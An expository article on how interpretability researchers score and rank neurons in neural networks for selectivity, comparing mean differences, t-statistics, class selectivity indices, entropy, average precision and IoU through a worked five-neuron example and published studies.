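# Selectivity scores and ranking procedures for picking out specialised neurons

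## What are specialised neurons, and how are they picked out?

In research on artificial neural networks, a specialised neuron is one whose activity distinguishes one category of input from the rest. It might respond to arithmetic problems but not to sentences about people and places. Some of the methods for finding these neurons come from neuroscience, where researchers search for specialised brain regions in much the same way. A large language model contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers rarely inspect them one by one. Instead, they score every neuron, rank the scores and keep the highest-scoring neurons. There are many ways to score a neuron, and they can rank different neurons highest.

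### What counts as a neuron

A neuron in an artificial network is one of the many numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. Its value on a particular input is its activation. Researchers differ over which of these numbers to call neurons.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a long list of numbers for each token. This running list is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately, and in the narrow sense of the word a neuron is one of the intermediate values inside the MLP. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a study of three Llama-3 models, write the MLP's output as a sum over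 its neurons:

$$y = \sum_i H_i v_i, \qquad H_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers arriving for one token, and $k_i$ is a fixed list of weights that serves as a pattern to match. The better the match, the larger $x \cdot k_i$, which the nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns into the activation $H_i$. The neuron then adds a second fixed list, $v_i$, to the residual stream in proportion to $H_i$. An MLP neuron can therefore detect its pattern reliably even if what it adds hardly affects the answer.

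Many newer models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two such matches to get each activation. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) looked for emotion-related neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a gated model that handles both images and text. Each of its 28 layers has 18,944 MLP neurons, about 530,000 in total.

Other researchers score the coordinates of the residual stream. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, ranked 131,072 of these in LLaMA-3-8B, which has 4,096 after each of its 32 layers. The two kinds of neuron differ because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each of its neurons separately, which encourages the network to line up its concepts with single neurons. The MLP applies no such function to its output, which has the same coordinates as the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,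 suspect that this difference explains why they needed about a hundred times fewer MLP neurons than MLP-output coordinates to account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects.

Vision networks have their own convention for what counts as a unit. A convolutional network slides a small filter, or kernel, across an image and produces a map of how well the filter matches at each position. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) treats each map as one unit and uses the map's average over all positions as the unit's activation.

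Some papers use "neuron" more strictly, and others much more loosely. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reserves "neuron" for values that have just passed through a nonlinear function and uses "unit" for the rest. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026), even a row or column of an attention weight matrix may count as a neuron. The scoring methods mostly apply to all of these, since they work on any list of activations, but a finding about one kind of neuron needs to be tested again before it is applied to another.

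### Specialised for what?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, illustrates the ideal case with a neuron for the colour blue. Its activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related ideas. This standard is demanding because the neuron must respond strongly to one thing and nothing else, and must also affect what the model does.

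Many neurons are not exclusive to one concept. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes such neurons as widespread in large language models. In the image classifier ResNet-50, *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) found a neuron that responded to both lipstick and boar. Other neurons in the same layer had a single plausible meaning, including one for the structure of coral. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) sets out for language models. On this account, a network represents a vast number of concepts by spreading each over a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

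Single neurons can still be a useful unit of study. With a better method of attribution (an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the output), Arora and colleagues reproduced the subject-verb behaviour almost perfectly using about 200 MLP neurons. But a high score for one category doesn't show what else the neuron responds to, because the score reflects only the inputs that the researcher tried.

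A neuron can also respond to only some of the inputs its label covers. The arithmetic neurons that Naganna and colleagues describe respond to number patterns, such as an operand within some range, a result with a given remainder, or two identical operands, and one neuron may take part in several of these heuristics. A neuron that contributes to arithmetic may therefore be inactive for most arithmetic problems.

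### From stimuli to ablation

Researchers usually search for specialised neurons in five steps. They choose the inputs, record the activations, score every neuron, apply a cutoff to the ranked list, and switch off the selected neurons to see what the model loses. Different researchers could reasonably make different choices at each step.

The procedure begins with stimuli, the inputs shown to the network. Some come from the target category and others serve as controls. The comparison between them is called a contrast, and a fixed contrast that researchers reuse to find neurons is called a localiser, a term from brain imaging. AlKhamissi and colleagues, for example, contrasted sentences with equally long strings of non-words. Researchers must choose what the controls have in common with the targets, because the procedure picks out neurons that respond to whatever differs. If the operation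 prompts contain digits and the entity prompts don't, a neuron that responds to digits will be mistaken for an operation neuron.

Removing such a confound can mean discarding many images. Zhou wanted fear-related neurons for later use on photographs of earthquake damage, and had to make sure that they didn't simply respond to rubble. Screening out pictures of disaster and conflict removed 45 per cent of the fear images and only 7 per cent of the happy ones. Controls also vary in breadth. Zhou compared each emotion with neutral scenes, whereas *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) compares each category with all the other categories together.

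A neuron has one activation for each token in a prompt, but most scores use only one value per prompt. Reducing the activations to a single value is called pooling, and the method used is the pooling rule. For example, if a neuron's activations over four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 0, its pooled activation is 0 if the researcher takes the last token's value, 1.5 if she takes the mean, and 6 if she takes the maximum.

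Last-token pooling reads the one token that can draw on everything before it. Mean pooling treats all tokens equally but dilutes a brief signal, while max pooling keeps that signal but is more sensitive to outliers. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), last-token pooling worked best for environmental texts and max pooling for social and governance texts. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 rules on 17 concepts in three language models, scoring each rule by the chance that a simple classifier ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it. The best rule averaged 0.780 and the popular last-token rule 0.764, but the gap widened to between 0.04 and 0.11 for concepts of medium difficulty. Those classifiers read the whole residual stream at once. The choice of rule may well matter more for a single neuron, because there are no other neurons to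 compensate for a reading taken at the wrong token.

Choosing the wrong token position can invalidate a result. Zhou trained classifiers to distinguish four emotion classes using the model's internal state, so guessing would score 0.25. The classifier for the lowest layer scored 0.25 at the last token of the prompt. It scored 0.661 at the first token of the model's answer, because that token already contains the answer. Pooling there would have led to the false conclusion that the lowest layer represents emotion.

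Scoring then turns each neuron's activations on the target and control stimuli into one number, using a formula the researcher chooses. Average activation on the target stimuli alone is a poor score, since some neurons are highly active for every input. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, therefore subtracted the neuron's average activation on the other categories. Zhou computed four scores for each neuron and combined the rankings, reasoning that each score captures a different sense of "sensitive to emotion".

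After ranking the neurons, researchers need a rule for how many to select. They can set a threshold on the score or take a fixed number of neurons, the top k. Top-k selection always returns k neurons, even if the network has fewer specialised ones. Researchers also have to decide whether to rank neurons within each layer or across all layers. Naganna and colleagues kept the top 200 neurons in each layer. Lin and colleagues ranked all layers together, tried values of k from 25 to 4,000 and settled on 100 or 200, depending on the model and task.

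The earlier steps show only correlation, so the final step is ablation. The researcher sets the selected neurons to zero, or to their average value, and measures what the model can no longer do. The researcher must choose the replacement value, the tasks to measure and the neurons to compare against, usually a random set of the same size. The test also needs stimuli that weren't used in the selection, so Naganna and colleagues used 100 prompts to find their neurons and another 100 for the interventions. Selected neurons can fail this test. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found that switching off the least active units sometimes did more damage than switching off the selected ones.

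### Five neurons to choose from

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how much hangs on the scoring step. A researcher gives a model four prompts that call for an arithmetic operation, such as "12 + 7 =", and four about named entities, such as "Marie Curie was born in". After pooling, five of the model's neurons have these activations:

| Neuron | Op. 1 | Op. 2 | Op. 3 | Op. 4 | Ent. 1 | Ent. 2 | Ent. 3 | Ent. 4 |
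|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Which one is the operation neuron?

Neuron A has by far the largest activations. It peaked at 18 for one operation but reached only 6 for another, less than the 12 it reached for an entity. B never rises above 2.2, but its weakest response to an operation is stronger than its strongest response to an entity. C responded to only one of the eight prompts, an operation, so it could be one of the narrow arithmetic neurons described above, or the response could be noise. Operations lower D's activation as often as they raise it, but the activation still identifies the category, since 2 always means an entity and 0 or 4 always means an operation. E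 behaves identically for both categories, so it seems like the one to discard.

The answer depends on the score, and the choice of score depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the question is how strongly a neuron responds to the category, the size of the response matters, which gives A an advantage.

She may instead want to know how well the response identifies the category. The size of the response is then irrelevant, so multiplying all of B's activations by ten would make it no better or worse. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sorts sentences by a neuron's activation and scores the neuron on how consistently the target sentences rank at the top. This score suits B but underrates D, because D's operations lie at both ends of the order. Researchers who agree that they want to measure identification can therefore still disagree about D.

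Or she may want to know how much the model's output depends on the neuron. The table doesn't show this, because it records what activates each neuron, not what the neuron contributes afterwards. E could matter more than the other four. She also can't assume that a neuron is important because it identifies something well. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), the more class-selective units of some image classifiers tended to be less important. Importance can also be measured in more than one way. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a search for language-specific neurons in 17 models, in which the choice of measure affected which language showed specialised neurons and how cleanly. The only claim that held when the measure changed was that most of the models have some language-specific structure that researchers can locate.

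## How do mean differences and t-statistics rank neurons?

The simplest score is the mean difference, which is a neuron's average activation on the target stimuli minus its average on the controls. Cohen's d and Welch's t-statistic divide that difference by a measure of how much the activation varies across stimuli. In the table of five neurons, A ranks first by mean difference, but B ranks first by d and t.

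### The three formulas

For one neuron, let $\bar{x}_T$ and $\bar{x}_C$ be the average activations on the target and control stimuli, $s_T^2$ and $s_C^2$ the variances around those averages, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ the numbers of stimuli. Then

$$\Delta = \bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_C, \qquad d = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{(s_T^2 + s_C^2)/2}}, \qquad t = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T + s_C^2/n_C}}$$

The mean difference $\Delta$ has the same units as the activations. Cohen's d divides it by the standard deviation, which measures the activations' typical spread. Welch's t divides it by the standard error, which estimates how much the difference would vary by chance across new samples of the same kinds of stimuli. Unlike the older Student's t-test, Welch's test doesn't assume that activations vary equally in both categories, so it suits neurons like A that vary more on operations than on entities.

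Neuron A averages 12 on operations and 8 on entities, a difference of 4, with variances of 26.7 and 10.7. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{26.7/4 + 10.7/4} \approx 3.06$, so t is 4/3.06, or 1.31. Neuron B's difference is only 1, but its standard error is 0.115, so t is 8.66.

| Neuron | Mean, operations | Mean, entities | Difference | Cohen's d | Welch's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
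| A | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.93 | 1.31 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6.12 | 8.66 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D gets zero on all three scores even though its activation identifies the category perfectly. Each score starts from the two averages, which are equal for D.

C's t would be exactly 1 whether its single response were 0.8 or 800, because a larger response raises the standard error in proportion to the difference. It would also stay at 1 with more prompts if C still responded to only one of them. Ranking by t can therefore miss narrow arithmetic neurons. For example, a neuron that responds with equal strength to 10 of 100 operations and to none of 100 entities has a t of 3.3, whereas a neuron as regular as B would reach 43 on the same number of prompts.

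### Large activations and quiet ones

Ranking by mean difference places neurons with large activations higher. If every activation of B were ten times larger, its mean difference would rise from 1 to 10 and overtake A's, but d and t would stay the same. The scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. An MLP neuron adds $H_i v_i$ to the residual stream, so multiplying its activation $H_i$ by ten and dividing its output list $v_i$ by ten would leave the text the network produces unchanged.

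The problem grows when researchers rank all layers together, because neurons from a layer with larger activations can fill the top of the list. Lin and colleagues used a difference of means to pick concept neurons in models that take both audio and text, and most of the neurons they picked were in the later layers. The concepts may be represented there, but larger activations in those layers could produce the same pattern. Ranking within each layer would remove this advantage, but it would also mean selecting some neurons from every layer.

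*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that whether a measure depends on the scale of the activations matters more than its exact formula. The paper identifies neurons that respond differently to one language than to others by measuring how much a neuron's activation distributions on two languages overlap. Three other measures that don't depend on scale selected almost the same neurons, while two that grow with scale selected different ones.

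Some of the neurons this method found for English have negative activations. Earlier methods treat them as inactive because those methods count how often an activation is positive. A mean difference could in principle detect these neurons, but the models in the study use the SiLU activation function, which never falls below about −0.28, so two negative averages can differ by at most about 0.28. A ranking by mean difference would therefore put such a neuron far below A, however cleanly it separated the languages.

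The t-statistic has the opposite weakness. Dividing all of B's activations by a thousand leaves its t at 8.66, so a barely active neuron can reach the top of the ranking if its responses are regular enough. In the extreme case, a neuron that gives 0.001 for every operation and 0 for every entity has a standard error of zero and an infinite t. A researcher who wants both regularity and strength could require a minimum mean difference before ranking by t.

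Cohen's d shares this weakness. With the same number of stimuli, n, in each category, the two scores differ only by a constant factor:

$$t = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

The scores d and t rank neurons identically on any one balanced set of stimuli. As n grows, t also grows, while d settles towards a fixed value. A large t can thus mean a large separation or just a large number of prompts.

When the groups differ in size, d and t can rank neurons differently. For example, two neurons might each have a mean difference of 1 between 10 target stimuli and 990 controls. The first has a standard deviation of 3 on the targets and 1 on the controls, and the second has 1 on the targets and 3 on the controls. Both have a d of 0.45, but their t values are 1.05 and 3.03. The first neuron's t is lower because it varies more on the small group, and ten noisy readings give a poor estimate of its average.

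### From brain scans to language models

Ranking by t came to language models from brain imaging, where a scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) set out to locate language regions in each person separately, because these regions vary slightly in position from person to person. No voxel responded significantly in more than 18 of the 25 participants.

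The participants read sentences such as "THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG" and strings of pronounceable non-words such as "BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S". The researchers matched the low-level properties of the sentences and non-words, so that subtracting one response from the other would leave mainly the response to the meaning of words and sentences. Sentences might be more interesting to read, which could raise activity for reasons unrelated to language. In a second experiment, participants therefore had to remember what they had read, which takes more attention for non-words. The activated areas looked similar in the two experiments.

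Fedorenko and colleagues also required a region to respond more to sentences than to a resting baseline. Without that condition, a region could qualify if non-words suppressed its activity and sentences had no effect on it.

They selected voxels with a significance threshold, but later studies often take a fixed share. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, the researchers took the 10 per cent of voxels with the highest t values within each of six broad areas of the brain. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* describes taking the top 10 per cent within such areas as the standard approach. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) instead measures a voxel's selectivity for language as the difference between its responses to sentences and non-words, without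 dividing by noise.

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the contrast to language models, using residual-stream coordinates in place of voxels. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words from the brain-imaging materials. Models split non-words into many tokens, so the researchers cut every stimulus to at most 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar. Each model therefore probably received only the first few non-words of each string.

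For each stimulus, they recorded every unit's activation at the last token, after each layer. They then computed Welch's t for each unit, comparing its activations on sentences with those on non-words, and ranked the units from all layers in a single list. The 1 per cent with the highest positive values became the model's "language network", about 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B. Switching off these units damaged the models' language performance far more than switching off random ones.

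Sentences differ from strings of non-words in vocabulary and grammar, so a high t doesn't show which one a unit responds to. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the selected units on new material, including scrambled sentences, which keep the words but not the grammar, and "jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with non-words. As in the brain, the response was strongest to ordinary sentences and weakest to scrambled non-words. The units also responded less to equations and computer code than to ordinary sentences.

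The researchers built two more localisers in the same way. One contrasted 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones, to find units involved in demanding reasoning. The other contrasted 10 stories about people with false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs or maps, to find units involved in understanding other minds. A unit with a d of 0.5 would have a t of 5.5 with 240 stimuli per category, 3.5 with 100 and only 1.1 with 10. The t values from these localisers are therefore not comparable, and with only 10 stories per category, chance has much more influence on which units reach the top 1 per cent. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the small number of stories may explain why the units found by the false-belief localiser were more widely scattered across layers.

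### Choices that change the ranking

Two researchers can both report a "top 1 per cent by t" but compute t differently, for example by using raw or absolute activations. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and took the absolute value of each activation before computing t. The t-statistic then tests whether activations are further from zero on targets, rather than whether they are higher. A unit that averages about 2 on targets and −2 on controls has a raw difference of 4, but a difference of roughly 0 in absolute activations. A unit that averages −3 on targets and −1 on controls has a raw difference of −2, which becomes 2 if all its activations are negative. The choice makes no difference to the five-neuron table, where no activation is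 negative, but residual-stream coordinates can take either sign.

Researchers must also decide how to treat negative scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked only from the positive end. If a researcher did this for entities in the table, subtracting operations from entities, B would have a t of −8.66 and come last, even though it separates the categories far more reliably than E. D and E, with scores of zero, would tie for first. Ranking by the absolute value of t would return B to the top, but the list would then mix neurons that entities activate with neurons that entities suppress.

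Pooling affects t by changing the spread across prompts as well as the average. Suppose a neuron activates on one token in each of four operation prompts, each four tokens long, and stays at zero for all entity prompts. Its peaks are 5, 6, 7 and 6, but only one peak, a 6, falls on the last token. Last-token pooling gives 0, 0, 0 and 6, with a difference of 1.5 and a t of 1. Mean pooling gives 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.5, with the same difference but a t of 14.7.

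AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token for the language localiser and the mean over all tokens for the other two. In a public copy of their code, last-token pooling is the default for all three. Running the reasoning localiser with that default will therefore produce a different ranking from the paper's.

A single extreme activation can also reorder the list. If one of B's operation prompts produced 20 instead of 2, B's mean difference would rise from 1 to 5.5, putting it ahead of A, but its t-statistic would fall from 8.66 to 1.22, just below A's. The t-statistic falls even though the outlier favours the target category, because the outlier inflates the variance. Average precision, the order-based score in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, would be perfect for B with or without the outlier.

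Some units have unusually large or variable activations on all kinds of input and might rank at the top whatever the contrast. To test for this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences and labelled half of them "ungrammatical". They then selected the top 1 per cent of units by t in two separate halves of this mislabelled data. The two selections shared 1.03 per cent of their units, about what chance would produce. With real labels, the overlap was at least 63 per cent for every phenomenon, so outlier units can't explain the real selections. The mean difference would probably do worse on this test, because highly variable units show large differences even when the labels are meaningless, and would tend to be selected in both halves.

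The sentences in that study come in minimal pairs, which differ only in the detail that makes one of them ungrammatical. Welch's test ignores this pairing. Suppose a unit's activations are 10, 20, 30 and 40 on four ungrammatical sentences, and 11.2, 20.8, 31.2 and 40.8 on their grammatical partners. The averages differ by 1, but activation varies so much from sentence to sentence that Welch's t is only 0.11. A paired test first subtracts within each pair, leaving 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, then divides the average difference by its standard error, which gives a t of 8.66. The unpaired test is likely to miss units that respond reliably to grammar but also respond strongly to what a sentence is about.

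*Neural FOXP2* (2026) compares activations on the same prompt with a cue for English and with a cue for another language, then scores each feature by the signal-to-noise ratio of the paired differences. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive values, but the same calculation would work for neurons.

### More than two categories

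With several categories, there is no longer one obvious difference to take. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a score that adds up the differences between every pair of categories:

$$r = \sum_{z, z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

Here $q(z)$ is the neuron's average activation on words with the label $z$, such as "past" or "present" for tense. The method is called Probeless because, unlike most earlier rankings, it doesn't require a probe, a classifier trained to predict the label from the activations. It needs only averages and a sort, so it is very fast.

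The sum measures a neuron's sensitivity to the attribute as a whole. With three labels, it depends only on the gap between the highest and lowest averages. A neuron with averages of 0, 0 and 6 on three tenses therefore gets the same score as one with averages of 0, 3 and 6, although only the first responds selectively to one tense.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, later used "Probeless" for a different score. For each concept, they take a neuron's average activation on words that express the concept and subtract its average on all other words. Because this score keeps the sign of the difference, a neuron that the concept strongly suppresses ranks near the bottom, whereas Antverg and Belinkov's formula would rank it near the top when there are two labels.

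Lin and colleagues also subtract a baseline, but they first average within each of the other labels:

$$s(c) = \mu(c) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}| - 1}\sum_{c' \neq c} \mu(c')$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of labels and $\mu(c)$ is the neuron's average on label $c$, after mean pooling over the tokens of each input. Every other label counts equally in the baseline, however many examples it has, whereas in Fan and colleagues' version common kinds of word influence the baseline more than rare ones. With only two labels, Lin and colleagues' score reduces to the ordinary mean difference, so it would rank A first in the table.

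The subtraction only partly offsets the advantage of a neuron that responds to two labels. Lin and colleagues studied five emotions: anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness. A neuron that averages 10 for anger and fear and 0 for the other three would score 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 for anger. A neuron that averages 7 for anger and 0 for everything else would score 7 and rank lower, even though only the second neuron distinguishes anger from fear.

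## What do class selectivity indices measure?

The class selectivity index divides the difference between a neuron's average activations by their sum, so it measures the gap relative to the neuron's overall activity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues introduced this version for image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Neuroscientists use ratios of the same form for single cells, among them the face selectivity index. The formula is

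$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A neuron with the same average on every class scores 0, and a neuron that responds to only one class scores 1.

In the table of five neurons, A scores 0.20, B scores 0.33, C scores 1, and D and E score 0. C ranked third by mean difference, Cohen's d and t, but it ranks first on this index because of a response of 0.8 to a single prompt.

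### What the ratio gains and loses

Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten leaves the index unchanged, so neurons from a layer with large activations don't rank higher just because of their scale. The index can also pick out narrow neurons that the t-statistic misses. A neuron that responds to 10 of 100 operations and to no entities has an index of 1, compared with 0.33 for B, although its t would be far below B's.

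But the formula uses only two averages, so it ignores how much the activations vary and how many stimuli produced them. A neuron that gave exactly 12 for every operation and 8 for every entity would score 0.20, the same as the erratic neuron A. Neuron C would still score 1 if it had responded to only one operation in a thousand.

The index also depends on the neuron's resting level. Adding 10 to all of B's activations would raise its averages to 12 and 11 and lower its index from 0.33 to 0.04, without changing its mean difference or t. Neurons that are usually silent therefore tend to score higher than neurons that signal a category by small, reliable changes around a high level. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

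### Negative activations

The sum in the denominator measures overall activity only if neither average is negative. This was true of the networks for which Morcos and colleagues designed the index, because their hidden layers used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) states this assumption. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2021), Leavitt and Morcos trained networks for or against selectivity, and they too computed the index after the nonlinearity. They added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit never activates.

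When averages can be negative, the index can take almost any value. Averages of 1.0 and −0.8 give an index of 1.8/0.2, or 9. If the second average drops to −1.2, the index becomes −11, even though the gap between the classes has widened. Neurons whose averages nearly cancel out would therefore rank highest.

Most neurons in current language models can have this problem. The SiLU function lets activations fall slightly below zero, and averages of 0.1 and −0.08 also give an index of 9. In a gated MLP, the SiLU output is multiplied by a second linear projection of the input, and the product can be strongly negative. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that the SiLU output was positive about 25 per cent of the time and the product about 50 per cent. Residual-stream coordinates can also take either sign.

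One possible fix is to use absolute values in the denominator. Averages of 1.0 and −0.8 then give 1.8/1.8, or 1. This keeps the index within its range, but any two averages of opposite sign now score 1, including 0.01 and −0.01. In the residual stream, many coordinates could tie for first place. A researcher could instead set negative activations to zero before averaging, but would then miss any neuron that signals a category with negative values.

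### Four measures on AlexNet

Even with ReLU, a high index doesn't mean that a unit responds to one class. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, compared four measures on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They used the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, and averaged each measure over the units in three hidden layers:

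| Measure | What it computes for one unit | Last convolutional layer | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Whether all images of one class activate it more than any other image | no units | no units | no units |
| Top-class selectivity | Share of a class's images that activate it more than any image from another class | under 0.25% | under 0.25% | under 0.25% |
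| Precision | Largest share of its 100 most activating images that come from one class | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Class selectivity index | Gap between averages, divided by their sum | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

By the index, the fully connected layers look highly specialised. By top-class selectivity, they look hardly specialised at all.

The large number of classes explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a unit's average response is 1 for each of 100 classes and 0 for the other 900. Leaving out one of the 100 as the highest-scoring class, its average over the remaining 999 is about 0.1, so its index is 0.82. That is close to the typical score in those layers, even though the unit's response can't distinguish between those 100 classes.

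Gale and colleagues recomputed the index for each unit's second most activating class. The averages were almost as high as for the top class, at 0.46, 0.82 and 0.83. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its 100 most activating images was the orangutan, with 14 images.

They also constructed artificial units to show that the index can overstate or understate selectivity. A unit that responded to a single image out of 1,000 scored 1, as neuron C does. A unit that was active for every image, but always slightly more active for one class, scored only 0.06 despite separating that class perfectly.

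The other measures have their own faults. Precision uses only the 100 images that activate a unit most. For one unit, 95 of these 100 images showed monarch butterflies, but the unit's most common response to a monarch butterfly was zero. Top-class selectivity is very sensitive to a few strong responses to images from other classes. A unit in the output layer scored 8.4 per cent for goldfinches, although nearly all goldfinch images activated it more than most other images did.

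The researchers also asked 333 people to look at synthetic images designed to activate each unit as strongly as possible. In the first fully connected layer, people agreed on an object for about 3 per cent of the units, and the object matched the class identified by the index for only 19 per cent of those. In the output layer, the match rate was 95 per cent. The index thus seems to identify a unit's class reliably where the network was trained to have one unit per class, and poorly elsewhere.

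In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) compared selectivity measures across many models and found that the common ones bunch units near the bottom or the top of the scale. Bunching near the top is a particular problem for ranking because tiny differences in score then determine which units a researcher selects.

### Counting, ordering and thresholding

Researchers who work on language models often replace the average activation with a quantity that depends less on size. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, counted how often each MLP neuron was active. Their score, language activation probability entropy or LAPE, starts with $p_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and computed the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

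$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

A low LAPE indicates that a neuron is specialised. With seven languages, LAPE is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one and 1.95 for a neuron that is equally active in all of them.

The rescaling removes information about how often the neuron is active overall. A neuron that is active on one French token in a million, and never in another language, scores 0, the most selective value possible. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues took the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest LAPE and kept only those with a $p_k$ above a threshold in at least one language. The threshold was the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In LLaMA-2 70B this was 0.515, so a selected neuron had to be active on more than half the tokens in some language.

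Tang and colleagues also tried computing the entropy from average activations. Switching off the neurons this method selected for one language did more damage to other languages. For instance, removing "Indonesian" neurons also impaired Spanish. Counting activations seems to have helped, but the selection still depends a lot on the filter, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. A later variant by Zhang and colleagues builds the filter into the score by subtracting a multiple of the neuron's highest $p_k$.

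LAPE is still used. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies it to neurons and to sparse-autoencoder features, and other researchers have tested it on emotions.

Average precision, the order-based score in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, doesn't depend on where zero lies. The researcher sorts the stimuli from highest to lowest activation. At each target stimulus, she calculates what share of the stimuli up to that point are targets, and then averages these shares:

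$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i \in T} \frac{\text{number of targets at or above rank } r_i}{r_i}$$

Here $T$ is the set of targets, $n_T$ is their number and $r_i$ is the position of target $i$ in the order. A neuron that ranks all targets first scores 1. A random order scores roughly the share of targets in the data, so 0.5 is about chance if half the stimuli are targets but far above chance if 1 per cent are. The score depends only on the order, so *Psychological Concept Neurons* could use the values before the nonlinearity, including negative ones.

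Intersection over union, or IoU, turns each activation into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. Fan and colleagues applied it to individual words, with a threshold set at a percentile of the activations:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{stimuli that are active and targets}}{\text{stimuli that are active or targets}}$$

A neuron's score falls when targets fail to activate it and when other stimuli do. The threshold also limits the score. If the threshold leaves a neuron active on 1 per cent of words and the category covers 10 per cent, the neuron can't score above 0.1, even if it is active only on targets.

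On the five neurons, with each neuron's own median as the IoU threshold, the scores are:

| Neuron | Class selectivity index | Entropy (low = specialised) | Average precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.00 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The index and the entropy both rank C first because they favour rare activity, while average precision and IoU rank B first because they favour separation. B is no more specialised than E by entropy, since both are active on every prompt. A filter like Tang and colleagues' would remove C, which is active on only a quarter of operations. D would then have the lowest entropy, but it would count as an entity neuron because it is active on every entity and only half the operations.

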